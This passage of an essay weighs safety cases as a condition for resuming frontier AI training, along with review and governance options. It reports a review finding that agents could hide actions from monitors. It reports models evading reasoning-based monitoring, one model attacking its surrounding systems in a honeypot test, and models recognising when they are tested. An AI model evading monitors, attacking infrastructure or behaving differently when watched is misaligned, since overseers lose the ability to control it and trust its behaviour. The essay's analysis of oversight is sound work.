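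Since then, OpenAI has introduced safety cases, an idea that comes from industries where failures can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In that paper, as in most writing on the subject, a safety case supports a decision to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. It counts training as part of development, so a safety case could be a condition for restarting a training run.

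This has a real advantage over a general promise to be careful. The developer has to set out its claims and the evidence for each, so a critic can say exactly which claim fails. Consider a simple safety case for a training run:

1. The model can't reach the internet from the computers on which it trains.
2. If it tries to get out, staff will notice and stop it.
3. It has no inclination to try.

An outsider can test the first claim by attacking the barriers. METR and Redwood Research did something like this in a 2026 pilot review and found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired everything that affected its safeguards for released models, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The review shows that this kind of condition is a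 real test, because a company can fail it and outsiders can find out. It also shows why outsiders should get to check again before training resumes.

The second claim is getting harder to support. Much of the monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article from the Chinese business press, reports that OpenAI found Astra obeyed safety limits better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor, partly because it wrote out less reasoning. Pachocki conceded that such monitoring is fragile and grows less effective as models become more capable. According to the safety document that thezvi quotes and criticises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests.

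Nobody yet knows how to establish the third claim. OpenAI tried with a "honeypot" test based on the July attack, in which models were given the hardest hacking tasks but could attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs, and that Astra never did. But thezvi describes Astra as already highly aware of when it was being tested, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness. The absence of attempts could therefore mean either that the model had no inclination to attack or that it recognised the test.

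Passing more tests may not settle whether a system is safe, even if the tests are fair. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. Ignoring any improvement between tests, a system with an 80 per cent risk passes three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, so it would almost certainly fail at least one. A system with a 20 per cent risk passes all three 51 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk 73 per cent of the time, so we learn very little from three passes about which of these two systems we have. We can use tests like these to decide when to keep waiting, but not to show that the risk is as small as Agar assumes.

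It also matters who reviews the safety case. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to the public. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. All of these people belong to the organisation that wants to resume, though they may still be excellent judges. A government could instead legally require approval from an independent regulator. Bostrom thinks such a rule might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could define sensible criteria precisely enough.

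OpenAI's safeguards follow the same order as the three claims. The company admits that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relies heavily on barriers. This is a reasonable basis for resuming the training of a system that the barriers can hold. It would be a poor basis for training a superintelligence, because we should then expect the first claim to fail, and the whole case would depend on the third.

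If nobody can verify that a system's goals are good, a delay that waits for proof could last indefinitely. A fixed term would end on a known date, but the system might still be unsafe then. A government could combine the two by setting a term after which the delay ends unless legislators, after reviewing independent test results, vote to renew it. This would make an accidental permanent ban less likely and require supporters of a longer delay to show what the previous term had achieved.
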